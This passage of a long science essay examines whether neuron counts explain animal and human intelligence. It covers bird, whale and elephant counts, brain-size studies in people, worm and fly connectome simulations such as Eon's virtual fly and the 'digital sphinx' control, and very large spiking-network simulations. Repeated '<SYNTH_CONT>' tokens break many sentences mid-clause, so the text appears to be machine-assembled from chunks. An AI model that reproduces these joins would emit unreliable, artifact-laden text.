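Neuron counts only partly explain how well ravens do. A raven has far more neurons than its brain size suggests, but its pallium still has only about a fifth as many as a chimpanzee's cortex. Perhaps the cylinder task is too easy to separate the two, since an animal that is nearly always right has little room to do better. But *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also performed similarly to great apes on a much broader set of tests.

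Parrots can match or exceed crows in pallial neurons, yet the four species tested in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* did markedly worse than crows on the cylinder task. Either the neuron count is a poor guide to motor self-regulation or, as the title suggests, the task is a poor measure of it. Both explanations weaken the earlier result, because the crows succeeded on the same task.

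### How well counts predict performance

In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) say they know of only one study that tested measured neuron counts against behaviour in many species and also allowed for kinship between them. Closely related animals inherit similar brains and habits, so ten species of crow are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The study, by Daniel Sol and colleagues, covered 111 bird species and used reports of wild birds eating new foods or feeding in new ways. Species with more pallial neurons had more of these reported innovations.

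Whole-brain size is a much worse predictor on the same sort of data. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found almost no correlation (−0.046) between innovation rate and brain size in 144 species. Very large birds may be part of the reason. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins*, ostriches, emus and turkeys have big brains but poor cognitive skills, and brain size is related to innovation in birds once it is corrected for body size. In primates, the relationship appears with or without the correction.

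A larger comparison looked at how finely animals can tell quantities apart. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, combined 49 studies of 672 animals from 33 species of birds and mammals. They assumed that an animal perceives a quantity n with a random error whose standard deviation is w·n. The number w, called the Weber fraction, is smaller in animals with a sharper sense of quantity. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of correctly picking the larger of two quantities a and b is

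P = Φ( |a − b| / (w·√(a² + b²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An animal with w = 0.2 picks 12 items over 10 about 74% of the time, while one with w = 0.5 manages about 60%.

The best predictors of w were a general score for cognitive ability, which was available only for primates, and the density of neurons in the cortex or pallium. The number of neurons in the cerebellum had no effect. The density result supports the view that neurons matter, but it weakens the case for a benchmark based on totals, because density and number can rank species differently. The elephant has three times as many cortical neurons as the macaque, but at a much lower density. Bryer and colleagues used measured neuron numbers for only 12 species. For the remaining primates they calculated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass, as 37.8 million × M^0.891 with M in grams, so in those species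 the test could not separate neuron number from brain size.

Bears are another exception. In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave puzzle boxes containing food to 140 zoo animals from 39 species of carnivore. Bears did best, opening the box about 70% of the time. Yet the brown bear has only about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected from the mass of its cortex.

Caspar and colleagues object more generally that neuron counts may partly measure body size, since large animals may need many forebrain neurons to run large bodies. Body mass alone explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals, and about 90% across primates. The objection is a good one, but these percentages come from logarithmic scales, where a twofold difference looks small. Gorillas outweigh people but have about half as many cortical neurons, and Herculano-Houzel is interested in exactly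 this kind of difference.

### The elephant, and a change of region

Herculano-Houzel does not think the African elephant's huge neuron count contradicts her theory, because nearly all of those neurons are in the cerebellum. She thinks the neurons in the cortex are what matter, and the elephant has only a third as many of those as a human.

Herculano-Houzel chose the cortex as her measure at least partly after she knew the elephant's neuron count, and that timing matters. In the introduction to their elephant study, she and her colleagues write that they had earlier proposed the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum as the best correlate of cognitive ability. An elephant has 256 billion neurons in those two regions, while a human has about 85 billion. They end the paper by supporting a hypothesis about the cortex alone.

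In most mammals counted before the elephant, the cerebellum had about four neurons for every one in the cortex. Because the two numbers rose and fell together, nobody could tell which of them mattered. In the elephant, the ratio is 45 to one. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants compared with African savanna elephants* puts the number of separate muscle bundles in the trunk at about 90,000, and suggests that the trunk's fine control and sense of touch may account for at least some of the cerebellum's size. But Herculano-Houzel and colleagues themselves note that the cerebellum also contributes to cognition, so one cannot leave it out. Since the rule was revised to fit the elephant, it needs to be tested on another animal.

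### Counting a whale's neurons twice

Whales are a test of Herculano-Houzel's theory because their estimated neuron counts are so high. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used stereology to estimate the number of neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, of ten long-finned pilot whales, a kind of dolphin. The average was 37.2 billion, about twice the human number. Mortensen and colleagues concluded that neuron counts are of limited value for comparing the abilities of distantly related animals. Counting only cortical neurons, rather than those in the whole brain, does not help the theory here, because these neurons are in the cortex.

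This time her group had already predicted that a pilot whale would have only about 3 billion cortical neurons. The prediction came from *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, also from 2014, in which the group worked out how neuron numbers rise with brain size in hoofed mammals, from which whales descend.

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, then dissolved half the brain of a minke whale, cutting its cortex into 148 blocks and counting each separately. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where stereology had given 12.8 billion for the same species. The rule for hoofed mammals had predicted 2.9 billion. The rule is

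N = e^17.052 × M^0.600

where N is the number of cortical neurons and M is brain mass in grams. The ten pilot whales had brains of 3,608 grams on average, so the rule gives them about 3.5 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the published estimate.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high counts on undersampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, and the pilot whale study about 200. Undersampling can't be the whole explanation, because counting 200 randomly chosen neurons gives a random error of roughly 1/√200, or 7%, and all ten pilot whales had estimates between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Only a systematic error, such as sampling mostly the densest layers of the cortex, could turn 3.5 billion into 37 billion.

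The systematic error could also be in the new count, perhaps because the antibody failed to stain many of the whale's neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reply that their count of non-neuronal cells agrees well with the older study. But if the antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, enough to explain the whole disagreement, the count of non-neuronal cells in the cortex would be only about 7% too high, which is too little for the comparison to detect. The better evidence for the new count is that the two methods have agreed in other animals when researchers sampled thoroughly, and that the minke whale fits a pattern found in many other species. Using both methods on one whale brain would resolve the disagreement.

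The new count comes from a single animal, and Herculano-Houzel, one of its authors, edits the journal that published it, though she took no part in the review. Caspar and colleagues, who criticize her theory and had used whales as a counterexample, still found the count convincing enough to withdraw that argument.

Researchers first chose to count only cortical neurons to repair the theory, and that choice has since passed one fair test. But they could still use further corrections to explain away every counterexample. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues rank the minke whale between monkeys and great apes by its neuron count, but they also list reasons why its neurons might do less than a primate's, including fewer contact points for incoming signals and energy spent on producing heat. These reasons may well be correct, but if researchers apply such corrections only when a species performs worse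 than its neuron count predicts, no whale could count against the theory.

### Large brains and half brains in people

Among people, the largest studies find a modest link between brain size and test scores. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), Gideon Nave and colleagues examined 13,608 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, after allowing for sex, age, height, social background and ancestry. In 2022, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants, and most reasonable ways of analysing them gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s.

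A correlation of 0.24 means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ scores. If a person's brain is one standard deviation larger than average, the best guess for their IQ is 3.6 points above average, with a very wide margin of error.

The link between brain size and intelligence in people does not seem to come only from differences between families. James Lee and colleagues (2019) found a within-family correlation of 0.18 in a study of 1,022 people, after correcting for measurement error. Herculano-Houzel cited a study that found no significant correlation among siblings, but the early studies of this kind had fewer than 100 participants.

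These studies measured volume, and nobody knows how much of the effect comes from neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which people's cortical neuron counts varied by 100% or more, for example from 10 to 25 billion. Animal experiments give mixed results. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* reports that guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons. These guppies also do better on some tests. Caspar and colleagues report that the number of neurons did not predict performance in laboratory mice.

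People with only one cerebral hemisphere provide a more drastic test. In 2020, Salomi Asaridou and colleagues described a 14-year-old girl born without the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people. She was slow to start talking, but by school age she scored in the normal range on standard language tests and read words exceptionally well. Her spatial, number and reasoning skills were average or better.

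Other people lose a hemisphere in childhood, when surgeons remove or disconnect it to stop severe epilepsy. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested such patients on recognising faces and words. The patients averaged more than 80% correct, whichever hemisphere they had left, but did worse than people with both.

Most of these patients fare worse than the girl in Asaridou's study. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) followed children who had the operation, and many had low IQs afterwards. But many had also scored low before it, and IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 children with follow-up results. The disease that made surgery necessary seems to have caused much of the impairment.

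One human hemisphere should have about 8 billion cortical neurons, about as many as a gorilla or an orangutan has in both. Nobody has counted the neurons of the girl in Asaridou's study, and her remaining hemisphere may have an unusual number. Even so, she can read and hold a conversation with something like an ape's number of neurons in the cortex, the region Herculano-Houzel regards as decisive. The total number of cortical neurons therefore can't by itself explain the difference between people and apes.

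### Why more neurons might help

If neuron counts do track ability in some groups of animals, the obvious explanation is that a larger network can store more facts and skills. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that storage is enough. Someone who practises thousands of IQ-test-style puzzles has stored more patterns than a gifted beginner, but the beginner may still do better.

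Alexander's preferred answer is that brains have more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. Researchers who study artificial networks call this superposition. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Their joint activity is a point on a plane, and the best arrangement gives each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. A concept's reading is the activity along its direction. When one concept is active, its reading is 1, but the other two have readings of −0.5 instead of 0. When two are active together, each has a reading of only 0.5. With a third neuron, all three directions could be at right angles, and the concepts would no longer interfere with each other. More neurons could therefore make a person's thinking clearer without adding any knowledge, and Alexander suggests that this helps people search for a solution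 before they lose track of the problem.

A friend whom Alexander quotes explains this in terms of representational capacity, the range of patterns a system can express. You can express very little in a language with five words, but two languages with large vocabularies may be equally expressive. Approximating a curve with straight lines is similar. If n segments of equal width join points on the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, the largest error is 1/(4n²). That is 0.0625 for two segments and 0.0025 for ten. The friend adds that having more parts than strictly necessary can speed up learning, because there are many good solutions to find instead of one.

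Alexander offers all this as speculation, and says it also fits the way artificial networks improve as they grow. The explanation doesn't imply that ability keeps rising with the neuron count. Going from ten segments to twenty removes an error that may already be too small to matter, and extra neurons don't help a brain that doesn't learn to use them. Nor does the explanation refute Chittka and Niven's expectation that larger brains bring mostly finer senses and more storage, since cleaner representations might be no more than that.

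The animal evidence supports a link between neuron counts and ability among related species, whose brains tend to be built alike. One parrot's extra neurons probably work much like another's, because both birds grow their brains by nearly the same rules. But ravens and chimpanzees get similar test results with neuron counts that differ about fivefold. Extending the link to machines would require knowing how many parameters or operations do the work of one cortical neuron, which we can't learn by counting neurons in more animals.

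## The worm and the fly: models with every neuron in place

Researchers have mapped every neuron of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of the fruit fly. They can therefore build a simulation with one artificial neuron for each real one and a connection wherever the animal has synapses, without having to estimate how many parameters are equivalent to one neuron. Such a model matches the animal's brain in size, so if size were what mattered, it should be able to do roughly what the animal does.

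### Signals that the worm's wiring does not predict

Biologists published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, as The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to turn this map into a working simulated worm whose neurons drive the muscles in its body. In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) still described the whole-worm simulation as under construction. Modellers lack information about how the neurons affect one another. Computing power for the neurons can't be the obstacle, because a laptop can easily run 302 simplified neurons.

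An experiment on living worms showed how much a map of the neurons leaves out. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues bred worms whose neurons respond to a spot of light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they recorded responses for 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Under their strict statistical test, a signal in one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by some route, in 1,310 pairs (6%).

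Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram, setting each connection's strength by its number of synapses. Pairs of neurons that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more than others. But over all pairs, R², which measures the agreement between prediction and measurement, was below zero, meaning that the simulation had a larger squared error than a guess that gives every pair the average response. The fit improved when the researchers adjusted the strength and sign (excitatory or inhibitory) of every wired connection to match the measurements, but it was still poor.

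Some of the missing signals don't use synapses. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak synapses onto other cells, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. Three types of neuron responded strongly, though according to the wiring they should not have responded at all. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, these neurons responded weakly or not at all. The researchers found 53 other pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, some of them in less than a second.

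The measurements have limits, because the worms were held still and their genetic changes had slowed their crawling to less than a fifth of normal speed. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong. The evidence from RID doesn't depend on the simulation, though, since that neuron has almost no wiring that could carry the signals. Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting neuropeptides may work unusually well in an animal as small as a worm, so larger brains may depend on them less for fast signals.

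### What the fly's wiring predicts

The 2024 fly connectome links 139,255 neurons through more than 50 million synapses. The whole brain has about 130 million synapses, but the map can include only those with an identified neuron on both sides.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a spiking model, a simulation in which simplified neurons add up their inputs and emit a spike on reaching a threshold. The model has 127,400 neurons, from an earlier version of the map, and every neuron follows the same two equations:

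20 · dv/dt = −(v + 52) + g

5 · dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the input it is receiving, and time is in milliseconds. Without input, v settles at −52. When v passes −45, the neuron emits a spike and v returns to −52. A spike that arrives through n synapses adds 0.275·n to g, or subtracts it if the sending neuron is inhibitory.

Solving the equations for a neuron at rest shows that one spike through n synapses raises its voltage by at most 0.043·n millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts away, so a single spike can set off the next neuron only through about 162 synapses or more. The average connection in a later fly map has three synapses. A neuron in the model therefore needs many inputs within a few milliseconds, and which neurons fire depends heavily on which neurons connect to which.

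The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter, and all other values came from earlier recordings and models. Even so, in every run at a standard strength, the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis (the mouthpart it feeds with). When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs. The shuffled model had the same number of neurons and the same overall set of connection strengths as the original.

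The researchers also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because so few types move the proboscis that always predicting "no" would have been right for 87% of the 106 types. Excluding those 106 predictions, the model's accuracy was 84%. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would inhibit feeding, and in living flies they did.

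The model's failures had identifiable causes. All its neurons are silent until stimulated, and a silent neuron can't be inhibited further. In a living fly, some neurons probably work by inhibiting an inhibitor that is already active, and the model missed the effect of one such cell. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, electrical synapses and internal states such as hunger.

The wiring alone was not enough to model the fly's vision. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons that take part in detecting motion, with about 1.5 million connections. The map gave the relative strengths of many connections, but it didn't show how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is. The model treats all neurons of a type alike, which kept the number of unknown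 values down to 734. The researchers set these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips. They trained it 50 times from different starting points and never used recordings of real neurons.

The ten best networks agreed well with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types with a known preference for light or dark, the networks' typical response had the right preference. The networks also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons, the fly's known motion detectors, detect motion. Networks with the same wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still got light and dark mostly right, but they were poor at predicting which neurons respond to which direction of motion. The trained and untrained networks had the same number of neurons and connections, so size couldn't explain the difference.

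Training did not always determine how a neuron behaved either. One type of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the trained networks it responded to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in a third group to no particular direction. The networks that matched the fly had the lowest average error on the film clips, but their error was only 0.4% lower than that of the networks where the neuron responded to downward motion. Measuring only task performance would therefore hardly reveal that one of a network's main components responded to the opposite direction.

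Some researchers doubt that these successes will extend to more cell types. In 2025, Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University compared predictions from the connectome with recordings from the fly's visual system, and found that neurons with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin told The Transmitter that such models give a sketch of what a brain area does but are unreliable for single cells. A sketch would be good enough for a benchmark based on counts, but even the sketch comes from the pattern of connections and, for vision, from training.

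### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to some food, stops to clean itself and starts to eat. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described the result as "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", according to ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026). A few days later, the company explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

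The team joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. (Philip Shiu, the first author of the brain model, is Eon's head of engineering.) Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds in a loop of four steps. When the fly cleans itself, for example, the loop runs as follows:

1. Virtual dust on the antennae activates the touch-sensing neurons that would respond to it in a real fly.
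2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads through its roughly 140,000 neurons.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. If those for grooming are active, it sends a command to groom.
4. The body carries out the movement, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The brain model decides what the fly does next, but it doesn't work out how to move a leg.

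| Behaviour | Contribution of the brain model | What does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity of one type of descending neuron, which sets the speed | A ready-made controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs |
| Turning | Activity of two types of descending neuron | The walking controller, with the strength of the turn set by hand |
| Grooming | The path from touch neurons to the command to groom | A controller moves the forelegs |
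| Feeding | The path from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | The body model extends the proboscis |
| Seeing | Activity in visual neurons, with little influence on behaviour | – |
| Escaping | The path from neurons that detect approaching objects to escape neurons | Nothing yet: the body can't perform the escape |

Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict much of what the car will do without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but the simulated body already came with the controllers that produce its movements. A few lines of code that switched on the same controllers in response to dust and sugar would probably have produced a similar video. The brain model does contribute something, since the path from sugar to MN9 almost always failed when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connections. But they had already demonstrated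 that path without a body.

Eon's own account is much more cautious than its announcement. In it, the company calls the visual activity "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states are largely missing, so the simulated fly is never hungry or full. The system reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly, and the team chose by hand how strongly each of that handful affects the body. Eon also writes that the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

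Many neuroscientists objected to the word "upload". Srinivas Turaga, who led the work on the visual model with Jakob Macke, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agrees, saying the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

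Accounts differ on how Eon joined the parts. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and gradually adopts those that earn a higher score. According to Eon's post, the team chose the links by hand, with reinforcement learning as an alternative, and used slightly modified NeuroMechFly walking controllers, which had been trained to imitate flies. Both accounts could be partly right about the controllers, because researchers sometimes use reinforcement learning to train a network to imitate an animal, but they can't both be right about the link between brain and body. Eon's post is the better source here because it is first-hand and more specific, though Eon had not released enough detail for outsiders to check it.

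### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A simulated fly's good walking is evidence that its brain is a good copy only if a bad copy would walk less well. To test this, Bingni Brunton and her team at the University of Washington gave a simulated fly a plainly wrong brain, using the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm without legs. They posted the work, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), as a preprint two weeks after Eon's announcement, and the journal *eLife* published it with reviews in August.

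The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the angles and movements of its joints. The researchers fed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so a neuron for smell might receive the angle of a knee. The activity then spread through the worm's wiring. A separate artificial network, the decoder, translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the 42 motors that move the fly's legs. The researchers trained only this decoder, using reinforcement learning, to reproduce the movements of real flies.

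With the wiring of a legless worm, the model walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Brunton and colleagues call this result scientifically meaningless, which makes it useful as a control experiment. It changes the brain's wiring, which is what models of this kind are meant to test, and keeps the rest of the set-up the same. If a worm's wiring leads to the same walking as a fly's, the walking is no evidence that the model's brain works like a fly's, because the trained decoder can make up for whatever is wrong with the brain.

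The fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, yet in the sphinx the worm's was enough to imitate a walk. We therefore can't infer from a realistic walk how large the simulated brain has to be. The sphinx also doesn't show that 302 neurons can control a fly, because much of the control came from the decoder.

Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network would do equally well, but they did not test one, and a journal reviewer asked them to. Other reviewers pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically when they crawl, so their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. They also expect that a task such as navigating by sight would be harder to fake. If Eon's post is accurate, Eon set the links between brain and body by hand, so the sphinx tests a different design. The matching control for Eon would keep its links and controllers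 but scramble the connections in the brain model.

Brunton and colleagues don't reject connectome models in general. Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill were among the researchers who simulated the wiring of the fly's nerve cord, which is like a spinal cord, and identified a small circuit that seems to generate the rhythm of walking. Other modellers point to the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons whose activity shifts as the fly turns. A spiking model built from the wiring of one brain region reproduced this behaviour over a wide range of settings. Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of the 2024 fly connectome, told The Transmitter that the map saves researchers years of searching for the neurons behind a behaviour. These examples are good evidence that wiring is informative, but they concern particular circuits. None of them shows that a simulation of the complete wiring diagram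 would behave like the animal.

### Adding the nerve cord

Eon's fly also lacked a nerve cord, because the 2024 map stops at the neck. Two maps published in 2026 include the cord. The first, of a female fly, appeared in *Nature* in June. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, it shows that the neurons that move a body part usually get their strongest input from sensors in the same part. Rachel Wilson, who helped make the map, thinks that these local loops drive most actions and that the brain's higher regions act more like supervisors. If she is right, a model of every neuron in the brain still leaves out much of what controls the fly.

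The second map covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, which makes it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The version of the female map that Minnick and colleagues used has only 36 million synapses. Much of the gap probably comes from the software that detected synapses in the female map, which found about a fifth as many outgoing synapses on one class of neuron as an earlier map had. Synapse counts for the fly vary severalfold from map to map, as they do for the worm.

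Within days of the male map's release, people posted videos that seemed to show it playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the code where it was available and found that most of these demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one said that the simulated fly had been overtrained on a single music track, could not play others and made little use of visual input.

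Minnick and colleagues ran a more careful test in October 2026, with the control that the sphinx and Eon's demonstration lacked. They simulated all 172,433 cells in the female map using the equations and parameters of Shiu and colleagues, without any training, and connected the network to the NeuroMechFly body. One fixed rule converted smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and another converted activity in motor neurons and a few other cells into steps and turns. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odour.

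| Version of the fly | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired at random, with each neuron keeping its number of connections and their signs | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The rewired network had as many neurons and connections as the original, so the arrangement of the connections made the difference. At least for this task, this result is the strongest reply so far to Turaga's remark about random networks.

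The network contributes a single number to the fly's steering, which sets how strongly the fly turns towards the smell or away from it. Minnick and colleagues wrote the turning rule itself by hand, and it compares the smell on the fly's left and right. When they fixed the network's number near its normal value in an arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached all three, and rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. Before the number was fixed, flies without a mushroom body had reached none, and rewired flies had reached 0.1. So a constant could replace the 4,608 neurons of the mushroom body in this task. The measured wiring produced the right value and the rewired network didn't, but the task didn't require much more of the network.

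The mushroom body also behaved unlike a real one. In a living fly, 5% to 10% of its main cells respond to a given odour. In the model, about two thirds of them fired, and once active they kept firing with no odour at all. This spoiled an experiment on learning, in which the researchers weakened certain synapses whenever a simulated punishment signal arrived. The simulated fly learned to avoid the odour even if the odour had been absent during the punishment. It made the right association only after the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

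They tested the model outside the body on 15 pathways with known effects in real flies, and seven worked as expected. One that failed was the link from the giant fibre, a large neuron, to the motor neuron for the jump that starts an escape. In a real fly, this link works partly through electrical synapses, which the map doesn't record. The map has only 13 chemical synapses for the link, 5 on one side of the body and 8 on the other, far short of the 162 that a single spike would need to make the motor neuron fire. When the researchers added the equivalent of 208 synapses on each side by hand, the motor neuron fired after every spike.

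The researchers also tested how many neurons the model could lose. The complete model reached all three sources in its arena. With a random 20% of its neurons removed, it reached 2.5 on average. When they removed only the 1% of neurons with the most synapses, the legs almost stopped and the fly reached none, so the model did better with 80% of its neurons than with 99%.

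## Simulations the size of monkey and human brains

The fly models start from a map of the fly's actual connections. Nobody has such a map for a monkey or human brain, so researchers who simulate networks of that size start from roughly how many neurons each region has and which regions connect, and usually choose the individual connections at random. Some of these networks now have as many neurons as the human brain, as many synapses, or both. If matching the brain's size were enough to produce general capability, these networks should have it.

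### IBM's half-trillion neurons

In 2012, IBM was designing TrueNorth, a low-power chip with parts that loosely imitate neurons, and simulated the design with a program called Compass before the hardware existed. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), in *10¹⁴*, report a run on the Sequoia supercomputer with 530 billion neurons, six times the human number, and 1.37 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is within the range of estimates for people. The title refers to the number of synapses that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had set as a goal with the human brain in mind.

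The simulated parts were very simple. TrueNorth groups its neurons into cores of 256, and each core has a grid in which 256 incoming lines cross 256 neurons. Every crossing is a synapse that stores a single bit, which sets whether the line connects to the neuron. Each neuron therefore had at most 256 synapses, while Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012), in *Compass*, put the figure for the brain at about 10,000. The reported total of 1.37 × 10¹⁴ synapses seems to include the crossings that were switched off, since it matches 2.084 billion cores × 256 × 256.

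The IBM team took the connections among 77 brain regions from CoCoMac, a database of decades of research on the macaque brain. Within that pattern, they wired individual neurons to put the greatest load on the computer's communications, spreading the long-range connections as widely as they could. They did not choose this wiring to make the network perform any task.

The simulation covered 500 steps of one millisecond each and ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so half a second of activity took about 13 minutes. The team measured running time and message traffic. The network had no task to perform, and its cycle of operations did not change any synapses. IBM also used Compass for character recognition, robot navigation and other applications, but with networks designed for those jobs. Wong and colleagues state that they had not built a "biologically realistic simulation of the complete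 human brain".

### What a machine could hold

Headlines about more recent systems often report the size of the network a machine could hold, which may be much larger than any it has run.

Zhejiang University in China unveiled the Darwin Monkey computer in August 2025. According to the university's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025), it has 960 chips, each supporting 2.35 million spiking neurons and more than 100 million synapses, and typically uses 2,000 watts. In total, the machine can support about 2.26 billion neurons and roughly 100 billion synapses. The university says that the neuron count approaches a macaque's. This comparison holds only for the cortex, which has 1.7 billion of the macaque's roughly 6.4 billion neurons.

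Zhejiang University also says that Darwin Monkey can simulate the brains of roundworms, zebrafish, mice and macaques "at different neuron scales". The university doesn't give the size, speed or wiring of these simulations, or any measurement of how well they match the animals. The chips can change their synapses while running, but the university doesn't report that any of the simulated brains learned anything.

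Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports that the machine solved mathematical problems and reasoned logically by running a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops language models. A language model gets these abilities from training on text, and it has them on ordinary processors too. The demonstration is evidence that Darwin Monkey's chips can run a language model, which could be important if they use less power. It doesn't show what two billion neurons would do if connected like a monkey's.

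Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany are working towards a network the size of the human cortex on the supercomputer JUPITER. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) projects a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The largest network actually run for that paper had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about 1% of the projected neurons and 3% of the synapses. It used 1,024 graphics processors of another supercomputer, Leonardo in Italy. *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* (Tangermann) gives the projected numbers but describes them as a demonstration that such a network could run on JUPITER.

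Leonardo's rules did not allow a larger run, so the researchers made estimates for larger networks. They had each of four processors build its share of a much bigger network, as if thousands of others were building the remainder, and recorded the time and memory this took. Because the remainder didn't exist, they could not simulate any activity. This is a sensible way to test whether a network will fit into memory, but it can't show how fast the network would run.

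The 230-million-neuron network had almost no anatomical structure. Any neuron could connect to any other, and each received 11,250 inputs from neurons picked at random. Golosio and colleagues measured the network's build time, run time and memory use, but did not test it on any task.

The Jülich group's more realistic models are far smaller. One represents each of 32 visual areas of macaque cortex with a patch of one square millimetre. It has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, imitates the resting activity of a lightly anaesthetised monkey, and runs about 15 times slower than real time. *Multi scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2025) describes a human counterpart with 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses. Its wiring is based on brain scans, an anatomical atlas and synapse densities from electron microscopy.

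The group used the NEST GPU software, and the scaling study, published in a journal in 2026, is the newest entry in the software's list of papers, *Publications*. The full-size network on JUPITER therefore still seems to be a plan.

### A mouse cortex and a whole human brain

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has run a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. Dueweke (2025) describes the project for the Allen Institute, the Seattle research institute that supplied the data on cell types and connections. The simulation divides each neuron's branches into many compartments and calculates the voltage and ion flow in each, whereas most large simulations reduce a neuron to a single voltage. It shows the cortex at rest. Dueweke doesn't mention the simulation learning or performing a task, or say how its speed compares with real time.

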